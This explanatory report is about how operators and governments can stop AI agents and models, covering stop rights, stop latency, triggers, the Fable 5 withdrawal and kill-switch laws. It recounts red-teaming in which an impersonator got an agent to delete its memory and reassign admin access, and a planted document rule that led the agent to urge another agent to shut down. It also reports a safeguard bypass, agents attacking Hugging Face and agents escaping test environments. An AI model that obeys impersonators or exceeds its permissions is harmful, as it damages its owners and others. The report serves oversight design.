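The person on call may also find that the normal login is down, as Cloudflare's customers did in November 2025. Break-glass access is an emergency way in for such moments. The name comes from fire alarms behind a glass pane, which anyone can break, though not without leaving a trace. In the refund shop it could work like this:

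1. The shop creates an emergency account that doesn't depend on its usual login system. The people on call keep the password in a sealed envelope at home, because an envelope in the office safe is no help at night.
2. The account can stop the agent, but can't restart it or change its instructions.
3. Any use of the account immediately alerts several people, by a route that works when the main systems are down.
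4. The next day, somebody reviews the reason for using it, and the shop changes the password.

An account that bypasses the usual checks is attractive to a thief. If the account can only stop the agent, a thief could use it to cause a nuisance but couldn't pay out any money.

Phoning the payment service takes similar preparation. Its staff will rightly hesitate to freeze a shop's refunds at an unknown caller's request. The shop should agree with the service in advance on who may call and how they will prove their identity.

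### Checking who gave the order

An agent that obeys anyone who claims to be in charge creates the opposite problem to Yue's. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on a private Discord server. One researcher asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris.

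The researcher then changed their display name to Chris. This failed in the same channel because a Discord account keeps its user ID when its display name changes, and the agent detected the mismatch. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity.

The agent followed the stranger's instructions. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. It also went along with a request to shut down, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the agent completed the shutdown or only began to prepare for it. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that impersonation can work but not how often.

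Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but the model would still do the checking, and these agents could edit their own instructions. It is safer for ordinary software to check the sender before the model receives anything. The refund shop could accept stop commands only from logged-in staff accounts and send them straight to the gateway.

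Most of the damage to Ash came from the stranger's other orders. If the stranger had only been able to pause the agent, Chris would have found it idle with its memory intact. A command that only pauses an agent can therefore have fairly light checks, while one that also deletes files or changes the agent's owner needs strict ones.

Agents can send stop messages too. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher added a "security test day", and Ash then emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. If an operator lets its agents stop one another, it should check their identity as it would a person's.

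### Everyone, trained staff or two people

An operator can let anyone stop an agent, let only trained staff do so, or require two people to agree. Other industries have tried versions of the first two approaches.

Anyone may stop an escalator. In February 2026, an escalator with a marked stop button killed a man at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. Perez notes that two riders pulled at the man briefly and then moved on, so at least some people understood that he needed help. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that the same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July, and that this time a fellow rider pressed the button. That took about two minutes by Perez's account, and the woman hurt her hand.

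The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June case in which passers-by had also pressed the button, and rescuers freed the trapped person unhurt. These incidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, and the first happened before five in the morning, when fewer people were around. But they suggest that a right to stop is of little use to people who don't know about it or don't think to use it.

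Refineries give trained staff the power to shut down a unit, because an abrupt stop can itself cause an accident. California adopted its current rule after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, who may order one. The company must document both recommendations and shutdowns, so there is a record of any warning the operator rejects.

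The refinery rule may not last in its present form. CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) reported in August that regulators were moving to revise it after a legal settlement with the oil industry, and that lawmakers were advancing a bill to put its protections into statute.

California's rule for cranes is probably a better model for the refund agent. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 8 § 5008*, a crane operator takes signals only from an appointed person, but must obey a stop signal from anyone. An operator who doubts that a movement is safe may also halt the lift, which resumes only when the operator and a qualified person agree that it is safe.

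Requiring two people to agree on a stop would prevent some mistakes and sabotage, but it would make the stop much less dependable. With the shop's two people on call, at least one would respond in time to stop the agent on 99 nights out of 100, but both would on only 81. A missed call matters less for a restart, because the agent just stays off longer.

The shop could divide the rights like this:

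| Person | Pause one conversation | Pause the whole agent | Revoke credentials | Restart the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Their own | No, but can report a fault | No | No |
| Any employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person on call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with the manager |
| Manager named to approve restarts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a second person |

This would be wrong for an agent that can't safely stop at once, such as one moving a customer database. The refinery's rule that anyone may recommend a stop and a trained person decides fits that agent better.

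### Misuse and false alarms

Giving everyone a stop button leads to pranks. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

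British railways fine people who misuse an alarm. They have also made the alarm weaker. On current trains, pulling it between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This can go wrong if nobody answers. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. If the shop gives customers a button to report a fault, it should confirm at once that a person is looking into it.

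Misuse should be less of a problem among the shop's staff, because each pause carries the name of the person who ordered it. Honest mistakes are more likely, but a false pause with forty conversations open costs at most €200 of a clerk's time. A fault that pays out one wrongful €60 refund a minute for eight hours costs €28,800. A false pause every week for a year would cost at most €10,400, so the shop would still save money overall if one other pause prevented that loss.

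That calculation assumes that a false pause ends quickly. If the agent could not restart until morning, about 100 customers would have to wait. The full checks for a return to service should therefore apply only when the shop has found a fault. If two people look at the recent refunds and find nothing wrong, they should be able to restart the agent within minutes. If someone repeatedly pauses the agent out of malice or with a stolen login, the shop can suspend that account's right to pause and leave everyone else's in place.

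### Rights that trained people don't use

Airline pilots have the training and authority to break off a bad landing, but they seldom do. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it nears the runway. Written airline policy then usually requires a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs and tries again. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around.

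*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used surveys of pilots and airline managers to find out why. Pilots did not find the criteria for a go-around realistic. Managers were generally disengaged from the problem and saw little risk in it.

Most of the other 388 aircraft land without incident. In *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns that crews and airlines can mistake an uneventful landing for evidence that the margin was acceptable. The regulator's data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing an unstable approach makes a bad outcome 80 to 100 times more likely. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) adds that incident reports and airlines' data point to a worsening trend.

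The pilots in the other 97 per cent of cases were not necessarily wrong to continue, because a go-around has risks of its own. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots should go around only when continuing is the riskier choice, and that the existing guidance may encourage go-arounds for approaches of very low risk.

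They recommend that managers follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The refund shop could likewise review alerts that didn't lead anyone to pause the agent. If it reviews only the pauses, staff will learn that they will be questioned about a false alarm but often not about a missed fault.

### Stop latency

Stop latency is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the agent can no longer act. It has three parts:

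Stop latency = detection + decision + propagation

Detection lasts until somebody or something notices the fault, decision lasts until a person orders the stop, and propagation lasts until the stop has taken effect everywhere. For example, a retailer's agent might pay out $1,000 a minute in wrong refunds. If an alert arrives after 6 minutes, the person on call takes 5 minutes to decide, and the stop takes 4 minutes to reach every copy of the agent, the total latency is 15 minutes and the retailer loses $15,000.

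| Change | Latency in minutes | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | $15,000 |
| Better monitoring raises the alert after 2 minutes | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 | $11,000 |
| The person on call can decide alone, in 1 minute | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 | $11,000 |
| A faster control reaches every copy in 1 minute | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 | $12,000 |
| All three | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | $4,000 |

Real cases differ in whether the failure was in noticing the problem, deciding to act or making the stop take effect. At Davis station people could see the danger, and the delay was in deciding what to do. Yue decided within minutes, but her order had no effect. The agents that ran up a $47,000 bill went unnoticed for eleven days. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of Tay's 16 hours went to each step, because the company didn't disclose when it first saw the problem. An operator that times each step during drills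 will know which one to shorten first.

### When a person is too slow

Some harm is done before anyone can react. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Even with its best arrangement, the retailer would lose $4,000. If it can't accept that loss, it needs a limit that takes effect without human action.

Suppose the agent's genuine refunds come to $200 a minute, or $2,000 in any ten minutes. The retailer sets a cap that pauses the agent when refunds over the last ten minutes reach $4,000. If a fault adds $1,000 a minute, the total reaches the cap after two minutes, by which time the retailer has lost $2,000.

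A cap on total spending does little to stop a single large action. If the agent can send one wrong payment of $40,000, an alert or running total will register it only after the money has gone, so the gateway has to hold such a payment until a person approves it. Stanford Law School makes a similar point about guidelines from Berkeley, which recommend human checks once an agent has made a certain number of calls or worked unsupervised for a certain time. By then the agent may already have taken the steps that matter, so Stanford favours approval before any action above a set level of risk.

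A clerk who has to confirm 300 refunds a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. The retailer should therefore require approval only for the few actions that nobody can reverse or that would do unacceptable harm on their own, and use caps to limit harm that builds up from many small actions.

### How sure to be before stopping

Whoever sees the alert rarely knows whether the fault is real. They should stop the agent, rather than do nothing, when

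probability of a real fault × loss that stopping would avoid > cost of stopping

If the retailer stands to lose another $40,000 and a pause costs $2,000, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 40,000, or 5 per cent. The calculation includes only losses that a stop can still prevent, not money already paid out. The cost of stopping includes delays to customers, staff time and any damage from the interruption itself. If only $10,000 were still at risk, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

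At a threshold of 5 per cent, many justified stops will turn out to be false alarms. Twenty pauses, each made at exactly a 5 per cent chance of a fault, would cost $40,000 and on average catch one real fault, which would also have cost $40,000. An employee who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence than the retailer should want.

The formula compares stopping with doing nothing, but a quick check can be better than either. Each minute of checking costs $1,000 if the fault is real, but the check avoids a $2,000 pause if it isn't. A check that will show whether the fault is real is therefore worth up to 18 minutes when the chance of a real fault is 10 per cent, and up to two minutes when it is 50 per cent.

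The employee only has to check whether refunds are going wrong, and can look for the cause after the agent has stopped. Knight Capital's staff instead looked for the cause while the firm kept trading. If the employee can't check within the time limit, they should pause the agent.

Someone woken at three in the morning can't tell a 4 per cent chance from a 6 per cent chance, so the retailer should do the arithmetic beforehand and turn it into plain instructions, such as "pause the agent if two customers report refunds they didn't ask for". Where a fault could injure someone or bankrupt the business, the retailer should set the threshold for pausing lower than expected cost alone would justify.

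### Automatic triggers and human judgement

Software can apply some of these instructions itself. Three common triggers each miss a different kind of fault:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Likely false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending cap | Fast losses | Slow losses that stay under the cap | A courier loses a van full of parcels, and genuine claims surge |
| Error rate | Broken tools and rejected requests | Wrong refunds that go through normally | The courier's tracking page goes down |
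| Repeated actions | An agent stuck in a loop | A different mistake each time | A customer loses two identical lamps |

A fault can cost a lot of money without reaching a spending cap. One that added $150 a minute would bring the retailer's ten-minute total to $3,500, below the $4,000 cap, but would cost $9,000 an hour. A second cap on each day's total would catch it eventually, but a person who read a few refunds might well catch it sooner.

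Some monitors are designed to predict violations before they happen. Perez describes a study of agents that gradually drift out of bounds through small steps that each look sensible. A simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of the violations, on average nearly four steps ahead. That would give an operator time to step in, if the monitor didn't also raise too many false alarms.

The stopping threshold can help decide which triggers should pause the agent automatically. Suppose the retailer's agent has a fault on 100 days out of 10,000, and an alarm sounds on 90 of those days. It also sounds on 5 per cent of the 9,900 normal days, giving 495 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is then 90 ÷ 585, or about 15 per cent. This is above the stopping threshold of 5 per cent, so the alarm should pause the agent unless someone can check very quickly. If the alarm sounded on 20 per cent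 of normal days, the chance would be about 4 per cent, and the alarm should call a person instead.

People are poor at watching for rare events, and they can explain an alarm away. In 2014, pressure alarms sounded during a gas leak that killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Perez recounts that staff attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. An automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the alarm correctly. Blajev and Curtis think automated warnings could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions, although the pilot still makes the choice.

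People are better than automated monitors at catching faults that nobody thought to measure. The retailer may first learn of a wrongful refund when a puzzled customer calls. It should treat such calls as a trigger too, and let whoever answers them pause the agent.

An automatic trigger should never restart the agent it has paused. A paused agent issues no refunds, so a program that restarted it once spending looked normal would restart the faulty agent every few minutes.

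## Who outside the operator can order a stop, and what does the law require?

The refund shop can decide which employees may pause its agent, but it has no say if a government orders the provider to withdraw the model the agent runs on. In June 2026, a government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Few laws yet set out who may give such an order, on what evidence, or for how long.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

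Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders because it was so good at finding software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests.

On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) give the main events of Friday 12 June, in US eastern time:

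- In the early hours of the working day, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, without success.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written directive.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

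The 90-minute deadline therefore came by phone, hours before the written directive, and Anthropic missed it. The company complied less than five hours after receiving the directive.

The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

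Formally, this restricted one group of users, but the government appears to have wanted a full withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What customers lost

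Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its other models, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. But The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* pointed out that Anthropic did not control when the withdrawn models would return, so businesses could not plan around a date.

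Some businesses may not have known they depended on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that sales tools, coding programs and autonomous agents could be calling the model in the background, and that some software automatically adopts the latest version. A shop whose refund agent updated this way could have moved to Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost the agent on the Friday night, unless it had prepared a fallback.

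Greenberg Traurig also advised customers to check their contracts and data rules before sending the same work to another model, and to record when they lost access and what they used instead. The firm called the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

### The dispute over the evidence

In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accuses Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 even though it knew that someone could bypass the safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue", and another says the government would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

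Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also disputed the technical case, saying that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic argued that no company can make a model that nobody can trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

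Outside experts largely supported Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the response didn't fit the findings. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration, saying that leading rival models had the same weakness.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, though many of the tests are its own and Moussouris got the report from the company. The government's side is hard to judge because, as Perez notes, it has published neither the directive nor a specific national security finding. Its complaint about Anthropic's conduct is a separate matter, because a provider can reasonably pause a model while it checks a warning, even if the warning later proves weak.

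### The staged return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and proposed changes to its safeguards. According to a US official, the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, as did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

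On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. On 1 July, after the public had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days, Anthropic restored it worldwide on its own services, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found basic biology questions censored too.

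The staged return to service resembles good practice because a small group went first and somebody outside the company checked the repair. But nobody had published the conditions for return beforehand, so Anthropic had to learn what would satisfy the agencies as it went.

### Hugging Face and an intruder nobody could name

The next month, an outsider stopped a group of agents without an order. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, about 700 of the company's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face's security team and agents noticed and stopped the intrusion. They did not know where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

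A government with full legal power to halt the attack would have had nobody to send the order to. Hugging Face could act because it controlled the systems under attack, just as a payment service can refuse a faulty agent's refunds without knowing who runs the agent. But it could only shut the agents out of its own systems, not switch them off.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with stopping AI systems in three places. One of these, Article 14(4)(e), requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the list.

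Perez objects that the requirement leaves hard questions open, such as who may press the button, when, and what counts as a safe state. Suppose an employer stops an agent because of a fault halfway through screening 500 job applications, after it has sent 200 rejections. Stopping the agent arguably doesn't put the system in a safe state, because some of the rejected applicants may have lost a job through the fault.

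Article 26(5) applies to the operator, which the Act calls the deployer. If an operator has reason to think a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Because this makes stopping a duty, it could help in cases like the many incidents in Perez's data where somebody could have stopped a system but didn't.

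Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties may therefore not bind operators yet.

Article 93 gives the Commission power over general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots and agents. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer binding commitments. It can fine a provider that ignores a request. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so Article 93 is the only one of the three provisions the Commission can already use. If the Commission used it against the provider of the refund agent's model, the shop would lose its agent even though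 the Act doesn't require the shop to stop it.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Perez cites South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which includes an "emergency shutdown" for what it calls intelligent information services. Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026. After a serious incident, it requires developers and providers to urgently repair, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can demand a suspension if necessary.

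China's 2023 rules for generative AI services focus on content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, and must restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service. These rules suit a chatbot that writes something forbidden, as BabyQ did, better than they suit the refund agent, which can pay out money wrongly without writing anything illegal.

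Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The count is rough, since the EU's AI Act covers 27 countries but is counted once. The missing rules on restarting probably matter more in practice. Anthropic's models were off for about 19 days, and most of that time was spent working out how to bring them back.

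### American proposals

Perez reported in October 2026 that Congress had enacted no general law on stopping AI systems. An executive order on AI security from early June does not specify who may order a halt, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request, but it did so under protest and under voluntary agreements.

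| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's S.B. 1047 (2024) | Require developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" | Vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (2026) | Require large providers to keep a shutdown capability, and let the government order its use | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; not law |
| S. 5417 (2026) | Require AI kill switches | Senate bill; not law |
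| Representative Thomas Kean's bill (2026) | Require AI kill switches | House bill; not law |
| Newsom's executive order (2026) | Ask state agencies how California could require a kill switch | Signed 18 September 2026; advice due by 16 November |

Feldgoise and colleagues still described the federal measures as proposals on 12 November. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

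Newsom's order revives part of the idea he vetoed, but it doesn't itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, connects the revival to public alarm over agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their test environments. Newsom also wants advice on reporting such incidents and on independent checks of companies' safety plans. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four outside advisers.

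Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, cautions that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends on what the switch has to do. Anthropic took two models offline in an evening because they ran as a service under its control. A developer can't shut down every copy of a model whose files are public, such as Galactica.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

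The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the federal bills that are easy to compare with real events. It covers companies that offer other people an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would exempt the refund shop but might cover the shop's model provider.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model running, end users' access, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. An emergency order would go like this:

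1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's files and operating records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
4. The government verifies this for itself and reports to Congress.
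5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and a company that defies it risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

A covered incident includes unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and "loss of control", which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that definition could cover a trivial malfunction, so the Secretary would have wide discretion.

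The bill would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal. The Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, and a bypass that people found by prompting a model does not obviously fit any of the listed incidents.

It is harder to say whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Government lawyers could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The ambiguity is awkward because the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, cites models already breaking into other companies' systems as the reason to pass it quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

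Like the instruments in Perez's survey, the bill has no procedure for returning a model to service. Orders have no expiry date, and the bill sets no test that a company must pass before switching the model back on.

### What companies promise

Until such laws exist, most of the rules for stopping a running model come from the companies themselves. Their published safety frameworks deal mainly with whether to build or release a model, as did the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic went further that October, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It has revised the policy several times since, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to what it would do today.

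Newer promises are more about speed. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to have staff watching for reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind, though the countermeasures need not include withdrawal.

OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When an automated monitor raises an alert about an agent, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the activity if they remain unsure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

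Any such promise depends on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and missed 20 every time.

The company also decides for itself whether the conditions of its promise have been met. California already requires safety frameworks from AI developers, and in his order Newsom asks how to have independent experts verify them.

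### Should governments have the power?

The main argument for letting public officials order a stop is that the company running a system earns money from it, while other people may suffer the harm. Anthropic declined to pull Fable 5 when officials asked. It may well have been right about the risk, but a company that was wrong could have given the same answer. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems at all.

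There is more agreement that the government should be able to stop a deployment than the June dispute suggests. The disagreement is mostly about evidence and procedure. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process with a basis in law. The AI commentator Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks the White House needs this power and deserves some deference in an emergency, although he considers its use against Fable 5 foolish.

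Critics fear that officials will make mistakes, because they may have to act on a report they have had for only a day, about a technology that the company understands better. Supporters can answer that a short stop needs much less evidence than a long one. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and that the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of harm. A one-day stop to let experts check is worthwhile if the danger is at least 5 per cent likely. A 19-day stop would cost $950 million, so the danger would have to be at least 95 per cent likely. This reasoning suggests that an emergency order should expire within days unless the government produces better evidence.

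Perez would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. That should reduce both unwarranted stops and failures to order a stop when one is needed, since officials would no longer have to choose between a rival's report and the provider's assurances.

A government could also use the power to order a stop to punish a company it dislikes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Some observers saw the June directive as a continuation of that conflict. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A White House official said it was unrelated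 to the contract dispute.

Nobody outside the government can settle that question, which is a reason to require officials to publish their grounds. The lack of a specific law did not protect Anthropic, because the government used export controls instead. A statute with defined triggers and prompt court review could leave companies safer from abuse than they are now, but only if the government has to use it instead of other powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would not stop officials from using export controls again.

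Fear of an order can also affect what companies release. One person familiar with the June directive called it "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now want to release a powerful model against the White House's wishes.

The third objection is that an order aimed at one danger can also cut off hospitals, businesses and the cyber-defenders who were using the model to find flaws before attackers did. The usual reply is to choose the least disruptive measure that works. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the government to consider slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving essential services to a backup before shutting everything off. In June, blocking the requests that Amazon had described would have been far narrower than barring every foreigner.

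A provider can carry out a narrow order only if it has built the means to do so. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and it needed about two weeks to develop and test the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. *The Once and Future Fable #2* argues that governments and companies should work out in advance how to take down a model, because an unprepared takedown is likely to be haphazard and destructive. Drills could show which restrictions a provider can apply within an hour, so that officials don't order one that would force it to switch off the whole model.
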